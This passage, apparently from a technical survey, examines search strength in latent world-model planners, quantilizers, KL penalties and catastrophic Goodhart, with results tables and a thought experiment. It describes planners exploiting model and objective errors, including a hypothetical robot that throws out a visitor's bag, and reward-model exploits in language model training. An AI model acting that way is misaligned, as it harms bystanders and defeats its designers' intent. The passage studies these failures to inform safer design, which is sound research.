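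The arm had to work from a single photograph of the final goal. The single-level planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, scored 36,000 candidates per decision and never moved a cup or box to its goal. When people added a photograph of the moment of grasping, the same planner succeeded 80% of the time with both objects. The world model and the search were therefore good enough, but the planner lacked a useful intermediate target. HWM finds most of these targets itself, so people no longer choose them.

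The gains don't come from the additional parameters. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, a single-level model with 98 million parameters succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 55% for one with 44 million. HWM could also match the single-level planner's success rate on Push-T in about a third of the planning time.

But the size of the gains depends on the baseline. DINO-WM's 55% at 50 steps is much higher than the 16% that Zhou and colleagues report for it at the same distance. HWM's upper planner may also choose a subgoal that the lower planner cannot reach. This happened more often on the robot arm when macro-actions had more than four numbers.

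### Moving the search into training

A network can also learn to output good actions directly, so that most of the computation happens during training, an approach called amortized planning. Nguyen and colleagues trained such a network on LeWM's latent states. It receives the current state, the encoded goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action.

The training involves no search. Any later state in a recording can serve as a goal, because the recorded actions did lead there. For a random time $t$ and a random gap $k$ of up to 50 steps, the training adjusts the network $h$ to minimize

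$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+k}, k) - a_t \right\rVert^2\right].$$

The network has 1.5 million parameters and trains in about 20 minutes per task. One pass through it replaces CEM's 45,000 predictor calls (9,000 rollouts of five steps each).

| Task | Network | CEM, standard settings | CEM, best of twelve settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100.0% | 84.0% | 86% |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% | 76% |
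| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% | 68% |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% | 90% |

The network planned 104 to 130 times faster than CEM with standard settings. Whole episodes ran only 2 to 38 times faster, because the simulator and the image encoder also take time.

The success rates depend on how often each method gets feedback as well as on planning. The network receives a new image after every action, while CEM executes 25 actions before receiving another. In a 50-step episode, the network gets 50 observations and CEM gets two. Frequent feedback can make up for inaccurate actions. On TwoRoom, the network accounted for only 20% of the variance in the recorded actions, yet it succeeded every time.

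It also learned something about routes. In an earlier attempt, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to recover the action between two neighboring states, which it did almost perfectly. But when they used it to follow a straight line in latent space from start to goal, it succeeded at most 34% of the time on TwoRoom, because the real route has to bend through the door. Refining the line with the predictor and choosing among ten candidate routes raised success to 48%.

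*Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares a network with CEM more directly. Its system, HIJP, trains the encoder, the predictor and an action network together. The action network learns to copy recorded actions, and the training also penalizes any difference between the recorded next state and the one the predictor estimates from the network's action. To plan, HIJP alternates between the two networks for five steps without comparing alternatives. The action network chooses an action, the predictor estimates the next state, and the action network continues from there.

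Across four tasks and four levels of difficulty, HIJP succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for LeWM with CEM. HIJP also planned 1.9 to 16.5 times faster with the same number of replanning calls. When Du and colleagues kept HIJP's trained representation but replaced its action network with CEM, average success on the three harder tasks fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because training had shaped the representation to suit it.

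For goals 75 steps away, HIJP also ended closer to the goal than CEM did on all four tasks, measured in the same latent space. HIJP did this without searching, even though CEM was explicitly minimizing the predicted distance to the goal.

Both networks learn from recorded behavior, which doesn't have to be expert. Du and colleagues describe the policy behind the Reacher recordings as almost random, and even such a policy provides examples of which actions led to which states. But a network trained on squared error outputs an average, so it can blend two good routes into a bad one, as MPPI can.

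Distant or unfamiliar goals are harder for such networks. Nguyen and colleagues' network reached 94% of Push-T goals 5 steps away, but only 70% of those 50 steps away. A different network, which Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate recorded actions, always succeeded when Push-T had a fixed goal but only 21% of the time with random goals. Search remains useful for goals unlike those in the data.

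### Better proposals for a short search

Another approach keeps the search but trains the distribution it samples candidates from. For a four-legged robot with eight joints, a Gaussian proposal draws random commands for each joint independently, which makes the robot twitch instead of walk. The world model was trained on recordings of coordinated steps, which contain little that resembles these candidates.

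*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks to close this gap. The first compresses each block of four actions into a code, called a skill. The second uses the current latent state to turn the skill back into actions, so the same skill produces different movements in different poses. A training penalty keeps the skills close to a standard normal distribution. CEM draws its first candidates from that standard normal, so they already resemble recorded movements.

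For a given state, let $q$ be the distribution of skills in the training data, $\pi_0$ the planner's starting distribution, and $e(l)$ the prediction error for a skill $l$, which can be at most $B$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{l \sim \pi_0}[e(l)] \le \mathbb{E}_{l \sim q}[e(l)] + B \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, \pi_0)} .$$

The model's average error on the planner's first candidates is therefore at most its average error on the training skills plus a term for the mismatch. A divergence of 0.001 nats adds at most about 2% of $B$, but at 2 nats or more the bound is uninformative. The bound applies to one prediction step, and only to the first round of sampling, because CEM then moves away from the starting distribution.

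With the same data and planner, success rates averaged over three world models were:

| Task and distance to the goal | Raw actions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard tasks, 20 steps | 87% | 92% |
| Four standard tasks, 80 steps | 42% | 62% |
| AntMaze, one cell | 49% | 83% |
| AntMaze, two cells | 0.4% | 38% |
| AntMaze, three cells | 0% | 21% |
| AntMaze, four cells | 0% | 6% |

Without the penalty, skills did no better than raw actions on Cube and clearly worse on the other three standard tasks. Learning skills mainly reduced the world model's errors on the plans that CEM tries first. It did not make the model more accurate on recorded actions.

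Couso Coddou and colleagues also tested a planner that draws one round of candidates and executes the best without refining it. For LeWM, planning over skills instead of raw actions raised this planner's success by about 21 percentage points on average. CEM's refinement added only 3 points over the one-round planner with raw actions and, judging by the averages, almost nothing with skills. In 13 of 16 combinations of task and distance, one round over skills beat the full CEM search over raw actions.

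Refinement could even be harmful. On TwoRoom with goals 80 steps away, one round of search over skills succeeded 94% of the time, while full CEM over the same skills succeeded 69% of the time. CEM may have moved toward skills that the model overrates, but the success rates alone can't show this. Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest keeping later rounds close to the starting distribution.

### Learned values

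Game-playing programs combined learning with a short search before the current latent planners did. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned latent models of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It also learned to estimate which moves were promising and how well the game would go from a given position, and it used both estimates to search a tree of possible moves. Because of the second estimate, called a value, the search didn't have to continue to the end of the game.

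Training adjusted MuZero's move suggestions toward the moves its searches had favored, and its value estimates toward the results of actual play, so each new search could build on what earlier ones had found. Playing real games also corrected the model's ratings of moves it had overrated. Planners that learn from a fixed set of recordings don't get this correction.

TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023, applied a similar idea to simulated robots. It uses a form of MPPI that looks only three steps ahead, and a learned policy supplies some of its candidates. The planner looks for the actions that maximize

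$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{H} V(\hat z_H),$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $V$ is the learned value of the last predicted state, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If $V$ were exact, searching one step ahead would be enough to choose the best action, however long the task. Planners such as DINO-WM and LeWM use the distance to the encoded goal instead, and that distance is misleading when the route requires a detour.

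Zhou and colleagues' experiments show both the benefit of learned values and their dependence on data. They tested HIQL, which learns values from recordings and acts without a world model. In a medium-sized maze, its successful runs averaged 34 steps, compared with 164 for ID-WM, but it succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 99%. On Push-T with random goals, HIQL succeeded only 2% of the time. When the researchers shifted and rotated the recordings to cover more positions, its success rate rose to 32%.

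### Stored search and the strength of the whole system

Learned proposals make it possible for a planner to search very little and still return a plan that would be extremely rare among random ones. Let $q$ be an untrained baseline distribution, $r$ a learned proposal distribution, and $p_q$ and $p_r$ the chances that a single draw from each scores at least as well as the chosen plan. Then

$$-\log_2 p_q = -\log_2 p_r + \log_2 \frac{p_r}{p_q} .$$

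The left side is the plan's total selection bits. The first term on the right is the part the search supplies when the system acts, and the second is the part training has already stored in the proposals. Suppose one in ten million baseline plans would score as well as the chosen plan, but one in ten learned proposals would. The total is then 23.3 bits, of which the search supplies 3.3 and training 19.9. Someone who examined only the planning call would see the equivalent of choosing the best of about ten plans.

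The bits on the left measure selection on the predicted cost, and the methods for strengthening planning affect that selection differently. GRASP and larger CEM budgets increase it directly, so they can also find more adversarial plans where the model is flawed. HWM and ID-WM apply selection to longer routes and add an upper model whose errors the search can exploit. They also let a planner reach outcomes that were previously out of range, which was the limit Turner and Tadepalli emphasized.

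Skill-JEPA raises success mainly by keeping the first candidates where the model is reliable, and its final plans need not have a lower predicted cost than those from a search over raw actions. Nguyen and colleagues' network and HIJP reduce the computation needed to find good actions, and neither uses predicted cost to select actions when it acts.

Plans that take less compute to produce can serve as starting points for further search. For example, Liu and colleagues' AntMaze planner improved its learned proposals with a few gradient steps.

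A rollout count measures only the search done when the system acts. Nguyen and colleagues' network uses no rollouts, so it is the weakest possible planner by that measure, yet it outperformed CEM with up to 30,000 rollouts per decision on three of four tasks.

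## Search that is limited on purpose

CEM misses the slit in the two-valley problem because of how it searches, and a better algorithm or proposal could find it. Nobody can say in advance how strong the search would be after such an improvement. A designer can instead limit how much more likely the planner is to choose any given plan than a trusted source of plans would be. This limit holds however much computing time the planner gets.

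### Quantilizers

The best-known design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. The baseline could be the actions a person would likely take.

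Let $\beta(a)$ be the baseline's probability of plan $a$, and let $q$ be the fraction (a number here, not a distribution as before). The quantilizer gives each plan in the top fraction the probability $\beta(a)/q$ and every other plan zero, so no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the baseline. If $h(a)$ is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \beta(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[h].$$

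Suppose one baseline plan in 100,000 does 1,000 dollars of damage and the rest do none, so the baseline's expected damage is one cent. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does at most one dollar of damage on average, even if every damaging plan is in its top 1%. A maximizer does 1,000 dollars of damage every time if a damaging plan has the highest score.

A planner can implement this by drawing $N$ plans from the baseline and picking one of the best $k$ at random. It picks each draw with probability at most $1/k$, so no plan becomes more than $N/k$ times as likely as it is under the baseline. With 9,000 draws and $k = 90$, the cap is 100, and it stays at 100 if the planner doubles both numbers. If the planner instead takes the single best of 9,000 draws, the cap is 9,000, and it doubles when the number of draws doubles.

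The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. If one baseline plan in 100 does damage and those plans happen to score best, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does damage every time. Applying the guarantee also requires knowing how often baseline plans do harm. If 10,000 recorded plans all turned out harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), and with $q = 0.01$ the bound on the quantilizer's rate would be 3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about three million recorded plans, all harmless.

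Replanning weakens the guarantee further, because the caps on the separate decisions multiply together. A robot that makes six decisions, each with $q = 0.1$, can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely. To keep the cap at 10 for the whole sequence, it would have to choose from the top 68% each time, and so would hardly be selecting at all. Ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary.

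Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the assumption that unscored effects can only do harm. People may do useful things that the score leaves out, such as turning off a gas valve, and a quantilizer can lose these habits when it discards most of the baseline. If unscored benefits can be arbitrarily large but unscored harms cannot, either full optimization or imitation of the baseline has a better guarantee than quantilization. If both can be arbitrarily large, only imitation has any guarantee.

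Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training networks to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed reward. In one task, a pinball game, the designer wanted a high score without the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. Compared with networks that imitated all the demonstrations, the strictest quantilizer did much better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

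A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called training a quantilizer an open problem. A latent planner avoids part of this problem because it can sample plans and rank them when it acts. But it still needs a plan generator that there is good reason to trust.

### The KL penalty inside MPPI

MPPI's original mathematics contains a similar limit. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used the method to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 100 km. In their derivation, the ideal distribution over plans solves

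$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_p[c] + \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, \beta),$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature and $D$ the KL divergence. The planner wants cheap plans but pays for moving away from the baseline. The solution is

$$p^*(a) = \frac{\beta(a)\, e^{-c(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[e^{-c/\lambda}\right].$$

To see why, take the logarithm of $p^*$ and substitute it into $D(p \,\|\, p^*)$. For every distribution $p$, this gives

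$$\mathbb{E}_p[c] + \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, \beta) = \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, p^*) - \lambda \ln Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $p$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $p = p^*$.

If every cost lies between 0 and $C$, then $Z$ is at least $e^{-C/\lambda}$, so the ideal distribution makes no plan more than $e^{C/\lambda}$ times as likely as the baseline does. With $C = 1$, this cap is about 7 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1. A planner that drew its plan from $p^*$ would therefore have a guarantee like a quantilizer's, with the temperature in place of the fraction.

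The two-valley problem shows how much the temperature matters. The baseline draws a plan in the slit 0.0044% of the time. The ideal distribution does so 0.017% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 76% of the time at 0.1. If the slit is a mistake in the world model, a planner at a temperature of 1 will almost never act on it.

### How working planners lose the limit

MPPI and CEM normally execute an average of many plans instead of drawing one at random. Carey points out that in a continuous space, any single action has zero probability under the baseline, so a planner that settles on one action has no bound on its hidden harm. This also applies to planners that minimize a weighted sum of cost and unfamiliarity, including those with Tian and colleagues' round-trip check. Such penalties can improve results, but they don't provide a quantilizer's guarantee.

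Many versions of MPPI, including the one in *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026), also move the baseline to the latest mean in every round. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) presents a derivation of MPPI that penalizes each update for its distance from the current plan. That penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance the plan can move over many rounds.

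Suppose the cost falls by 1 for every standard deviation the plan moves in some direction, and the temperature is 1. The ideal distribution is then centered one standard deviation from the baseline, at a KL of 0.5 nats. A planner that re-centers after every round moves another standard deviation each time. After 30 rounds it is 30 standard deviations away, at a KL of 450 nats.

The weights in *Soft MPCritic* (2026) include a correction that prevents this. If the planner samples around a mean $u$ with noise $\epsilon$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it adds

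$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\, u^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (u + 2\epsilon)$$

to the cost of each sample, summed over the steps of the plan. This keeps the penalty tied to a fixed baseline centered on zero, so the previous solution affects only where the planner samples. With unlimited samples, the plan in the example stays one standard deviation away however many rounds the planner runs.

CEM has no such correction. Picking one of the 30 elites at random in the first round of the released DINO-WM planner would be a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. CEM instead refits its proposal and repeats the selection. In the idealized calculation that gives 100 bits, 30 rounds correspond to $q = 10^{-30}$, which makes the bound useless.

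CEM can also favor risky plans when its evaluations are noisy. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that it optimizes a quantile of the results in this case, not their average. Suppose plan A always has a cost of 1, while plan B has a cost of 0 in 15% of evaluations and 10 in the rest. If half the candidates follow each plan and CEM keeps the best tenth, three quarters of the kept candidates are B plans that happened to get a cost of 0, although B's average cost is 8.5. A deterministic world model avoids this problem.

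Even if a planner kept its baseline fixed, that baseline would need to be safe. Gaussian action noise is easy to sample, but whether it is safe depends on the robot and its surroundings. Random commands that may only make a small arm twitch could make a heavy arm hit someone.

### Heavy tails and small KL

A KL penalty is weaker than a quantilizer's cap because KL averages the logarithm of how much more likely each plan becomes. A huge increase for a plan that the policy still rarely chooses therefore adds very little to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues' "catastrophic Goodhart" result relies on this property. They studied language model training, where developers use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its original behavior while it learns from an imperfect reward.

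Their theorem says that if the reward has a heavy-tailed distribution under the original policy, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL below any chosen level. The proof moves a small amount of probability to the far end of the tail. If a policy gives rewards above $t$ a total probability of $m/t$, they add at least $m$ to the average. When the original policy reaches that region with probability $\bar F(t)$, the KL is roughly

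$$\frac{m}{t} \ln \frac{m/t}{\bar F(t)},$$

which shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

Suppose the error has the same heavy-tailed distribution as in the best-of-9,000 example, and a policy copies the baseline 99.99% of the time and otherwise chooses an option whose error exceeds one million. The average error rises to about 150 standard deviations with a KL divergence from the baseline of 0.003 nats, while the average true value does not change. With normal error, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

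This policy makes the options with extreme errors about 500 trillion times as likely, which a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could not do. The quantilizer's bound on harm therefore still holds, though very strict selection gains little when the error is heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues give several reasons why the catastrophe might not happen. Their theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but not that training finds them, and the researchers think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. Their reassuring result for light-tailed, independent error also holds for the optimal policy as the KL penalty weakens, provided that true value is light-tailed too. Capping the reward also prevents the catastrophe but can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

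In a search for texts that exploit a reward model, the best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the original language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse exploits.

One of their examples shows why the error needs to be independent of true value. True value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score has a normal error only for options whose true value is between −1 and 1. A very high score then almost always comes from a large error on an ordinary option, so stricter selection stops producing better options.

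A latent planner that minimizes a squared distance cannot produce the unlimited scores in the theorem. But its world model can still predict a distance near zero for a plan that fails, and if the baseline produces many such plans, a KL penalty does little to exclude them.

### Search anchored to recorded behavior

Recorded behavior is a more natural baseline than Gaussian noise, and researchers have used it to keep planners where their models are accurate. In an early example, *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017), Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch found that a planner free to choose any actions often picked ones for which the model was not valid. They therefore trained a network on recorded action sequences and let the planner choose only among sequences the network could generate. Carey describes this as an independent rediscovery of quantilization, which seems generous,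 because the planner still optimized within that set instead of choosing at random from its highest-scoring sequences.

*Mind the Gap* tested a similar idea on a two-level version of LeWM. When ordinary CEM chose the upper level's macro-actions, the predicted first subgoal was much further from the recorded state than it was with the recorded macro-actions (an error of 0.35 instead of 0.08), but the predicted final state was closer to the goal. The lower level worked reasonably well with good subgoals, solving 73% of Push-T tasks with goals 50 steps away when its targets were real intermediate states from the recordings.

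The anchored search works as follows:

1. Encode many stretches of recorded movement and store the resulting sequences of macro-actions in a bank.
2. Build each candidate by picking a sequence from the bank at random and adding a small random change.
3. Score the candidates and keep the elites.
4. Refit only the distribution of the changes, then draw new sequences from the bank for the next round.

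The best success rates for each planner, over three runs of 50 episodes, were:

| Task and distance to the goal | Single-level LeWM | Two levels, free search | Two levels, anchored search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 25 steps | 94.0% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 52.7% | 42.0% | 64.0% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 65.3% | 70.7% | 68.0% |
| Cube, 50 steps | 52.0% | 52.0% | 54.7% |
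| Cube, 75 steps | 53.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

Anchoring helped a great deal on the two longer Push-T tasks and made little difference on the others. The table shows each planner's best result from several settings, which makes all three look better. Anchoring was clearly harmful in some settings. For example, it lowered success from 58.7% to 42.7% when the upper level planned two subgoals for Cube goals 75 steps away.

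This method has no fixed cap either. The changes can grow as CEM refits them, and the planner still minimizes predicted cost. A stricter version that allowed only 128 learned macro-actions raised success on the longest Push-T task from 20% to 34%. Allowing only 16 gave no improvement. The experiments measured task success, not the safety of the recorded movements.

Some planners use recordings without restricting the search. In *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026), a network trained on recordings adds new candidates in every round of CEM. These candidates can guide the search toward familiar actions, but the planner can still choose an unfamiliar plan with a lower predicted cost.

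### Smaller budgets with the same success

A developer can also limit the search budget. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller budgets that would work about as well as the usual 9,000 candidates in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* Their procedure starts with a small budget and compares it with the full one on the same episodes. It accepts the small budget once a statistical model of the results gives at least a 95% probability that the success rate is no more than two percentage points lower. Otherwise it collects more episodes, up to 100, or moves to a larger budget.

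Across 16 combinations of model and task, the accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full one and averaged 30%. On new episodes, 14 of the 16 planners were at most two points worse than with the full budget. Some of the results were:

| World model and task | Accepted budget | Success, full budget | Success, accepted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Push-T | 50% | 85% | 88% |
| LeWM, Cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
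| LeWM, Reacher | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 30% | 91% | 91% |
| Fast-LeWM, Push-T | 26.7% | 95% | 89% |
| INTACT, Push-T | 26.7% | 95% | 94% |
| INTACT, Reacher | 3.3% | 85% | 100% |

INTACT, which did best with the smallest budgets, has a trained network that suggests actions before the search begins. It needed only a single round of 300 candidates on three tasks. On Reacher, its success rate was 15 percentage points higher with one round than with 30. The differences for LeWM are small enough to be due to chance.

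A planner can choose different plans and still succeed equally often. On Push-T, INTACT solved 96% of the development episodes with either 8 or 30 rounds, but its first actions differed between the two settings in all 100 episodes.

The accepted budgets are less certain than the 95% threshold suggests. In one case, the procedure accepted a budget after 20 episodes, when the probability was 95.6%, but the probability would have fallen to 51% after all 100 episodes. Li and colleagues also warn that developers may need to repeat the procedure if the model, task or goals change.

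A small search budget differs from the kind of limit a quantilizer imposes. The procedure checks only whether the task succeeds, not whether it causes damage along the way, and a small budget doesn't limit the selection already built into a network that supplies the candidates.

### Developers' reasons to keep search mild

Developers have practical reasons to limit search even if they aren't thinking about safety. Anchoring, stopping early, or taking only a few gradient steps can keep a planner away from its model's mistakes. Smaller budgets also save time. With PRISM, another world model that Li and colleagues tested, the accepted budget reduced planning time on Cube from 34 to 11 seconds per episode.

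Limiting how far the proposal moves also makes it easier to reuse earlier rollouts. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that old samples become less useful as the new proposal moves away from the one that produced them. It also cites a planner by Walker and colleagues that limits KL divergence while minimizing cost. A limit on each update works well for reuse, but it still allows the proposal to move a long way over many updates.

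These reasons favor whatever limit gives the best results for the computing time. On Push-T goals 25 steps away, the unanchored single-level planner did best, so a developer choosing a planner by its success would leave out the anchor. The incentive to limit search to save time can also disappear when search gets faster. Li and colleagues found that the planners they examined encoded the same current and goal images again in every round. Encoding them only once cut a full search with Fast-LeWM from 11.5 to 4.7 seconds without changing the chosen plan.

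## Whether weak search is a safety margin

Developers limit search mainly to save time and get better results, so any safety that comes from weak search is a by-product. The case for relying on it anyway has three premises:

1. A planner reaches harmful extremes only if it selects very strongly.
2. Present planners select weakly.
3. They will continue to do so wherever the stakes are high.

### How much search it takes to reach a bad optimum

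The first premise has some support. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, people ended up worse off only in the last 1% before the maximum. In practice, weak search hid a serious flaw in standard machine translation models.

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and the program that uses it is supposed to output the most likely one. With a typical vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 pieces than atoms in the observable universe. Programs therefore use beam search, which builds translations piece by piece and keeps only the few most likely beginnings at each step.

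Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute the exact maximum. Each added piece multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a translation can only become less likely as it grows. Their program starts with the probability of beam search's answer as the score to beat, and drops any other translation as soon as it falls below the best score so far. This is too slow for everyday use, but it always finds the likeliest translation. On 2,169 English sentences translated into German, the results were as follows (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100):

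| Search | BLEU | Missed the likeliest translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beginning kept | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Ten beginnings kept | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the model's top-ranked translation was empty. For example, if a model gives each of 20 correct words a probability of 0.6, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 27,000, so an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 ranks higher. Beam search usually drops the empty translation at the first step, when at least ten opening words are more likely than stopping immediately.

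The translator was thus useful only because its search was weak. Larger beams came only slightly closer to the maximum, and even with 100 partial translations, beam search missed the most likely translation 53.6% of the time. Yet the larger beams still reduced quality. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that BLEU peaked at ten partial translations and that larger beams produced translations that were too short.

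But the same case shows why no fixed amount of search is safe. If a programmer had added the empty translation, the shortest possible output, to beam search's final candidates, the program would have output nothing for at least half of the sentences. That one extra candidate would have done nearly as much damage as an exact search. How much search it takes to reach a bad optimum depends on how close that optimum is to the options the search already tries, and the number of candidates doesn't measure that.

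Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to fix the flaw. When they required a minimum length, exact search still produced a cluster of very short translations. When they divided each score by the translation's length, the lengths were right, but exact search scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, slightly below ordinary beam search's 37.0. Exact search did slightly better, with 37.9, only when they removed the main error by fixing the length to that of the human translation.

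### Failed plans and harmful successes

The second premise is true if "weakly" means far from the maximum. Yin and colleagues attributed at least 55% of reported failures to search. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun said that most interesting search problems are intractable, which is a reason to expect exact search to remain infeasible. For example, the work needed to find the shortest route through a group of cities grows exponentially with the number of cities.

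However, current planners already select strongly enough to choose plans that work only in the model, as CEM did on Wall after 3,300 candidates. A plan that exploits a prediction error usually just fails, but one that exploits an error in the objective can succeed at something people don't want.

Planners might be choosing overrated plans instead of plans that would work and do harm. If so, better world models would prevent the first kind of failure but allow the second.

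There is good support for the first half of this claim. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, define a plan's regret as the difference between its chance of reaching the goal and the best plan's chance. For a plan of $T$ steps, they prove that

$$\text{expected regret} \le 2\,T\,C \sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the model's error on its training objective and $C$ depends on the data. Cutting the error to a quarter halves the bound, and doubling the number of steps doubles it. The theorem assumes a deterministic world and a planner that finds the exact minimum of its cost. Under those conditions, a good enough model makes strong search reliable at reaching the goal, whether or not anyone should have chosen that goal.

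The second half holds only in some cases. In translation, a better model reduced the problem, though Stahlberg and Byrne's strongest one still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences. But *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) argues that even a perfect model can have this flaw. Suppose one training example in 1,000 has an empty translation by mistake, and a long sentence has so many good translations that none has a probability above 1 in 10,000. A model that reproduces these data exactly will rank the empty translation first.

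In that case the error is in the objective, which treats the most likely output as the best one. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) makes a similar point, noting that the model gives the empty translation a low probability even when it is the single most likely output. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that the top-ranked outputs of LLaMA language models were still often empty, although these models had more than ten times as many parameters as the previous generation. Empty outputs were more common for open-ended requests. In models trained to follow instructions, the top-ranked output was usually good when it wasn't empty.

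Prediction errors can also be dangerous in themselves, as when Boney and colleagues' simulated reactor exceeded its pressure limit. A more accurate model would have helped, as long as the cost function penalized high pressure. Better predictions make a planner safer when its cost function penalizes the relevant harm, but can make it more dangerous otherwise.

### A robot and a picture of a tidy room

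This thought experiment, with invented numbers, combines both kinds of error. A household robot has a photograph of a tidy bedroom and searches for a plan whose predicted final view matches the photograph. In the actual room, clothes cover the floor and a visitor has left a bag on the chair that is empty in the photograph.

| Plan | Share of random plans | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
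| Put a few clothes in the basket | 1 in 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Push everything on the floor under the bed | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wave the arm in a way that the model wrongly predicts will clear the floor | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Put all the clothes away and leave the bag | 1 in 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Put all the clothes away and throw out the bag | 1 in 10 billion | 0 | 0 |

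A weak search of 1,000 random plans will almost certainly find the first plan and probably nothing better, so the robot tidies a little. A medium search of a million plans selects the arm-waving plan, which leaves the clothes where they are. A strong search of a trillion plans finds one that makes the room match the photograph exactly and puts the visitor's bag in the trash.

Now suppose the developers correct the model's mistake about waving the arm. The weak and strong searches give the same results as before, but the medium search, which had failed harmlessly, now pushes everything under the bed, including any breakable things among the clothes.

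If the developers correct the cost only by making it ignore the chair, the last two plans both have a cost of 0. The one that spares the bag is ten times as common, so a planner that breaks ties at random still throws out the bag about one time in eleven. Protecting the bag requires a cost that penalizes losing it. With that penalty, the strong search gives the best result of the three.

The planner's proposals matter as much as its search budget. Suppose a network trained on recordings of cleaners clearing out hotel rooms suggests the plans, and one suggestion in 100 is to put the clothes away and throw out any bag. The weak search would then find that plan almost every time. Amortized planning, in which a network learns to propose plans, can therefore undermine the argument that weak search is a safety margin.

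### Exploitable models and the safe horizon

A learned model that isn't perfect will nearly always misrank some options, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The paper compares policies, which give the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value $J$ is its average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A learned model $\hat T$ and the real dynamics $T$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

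$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

In other words, the policy that looks better in the model does worse in reality.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes a policy and all slight variations of it. On such a set, a learned model is always exploitable unless the policies rank the same in the model as in reality, or all have equal value in either the model or reality. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

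The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises value fastest in the model with the one that raises it fastest in reality. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises value in one and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the change form a misranked pair. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of $J$ implies that the two rankings agree everywhere.

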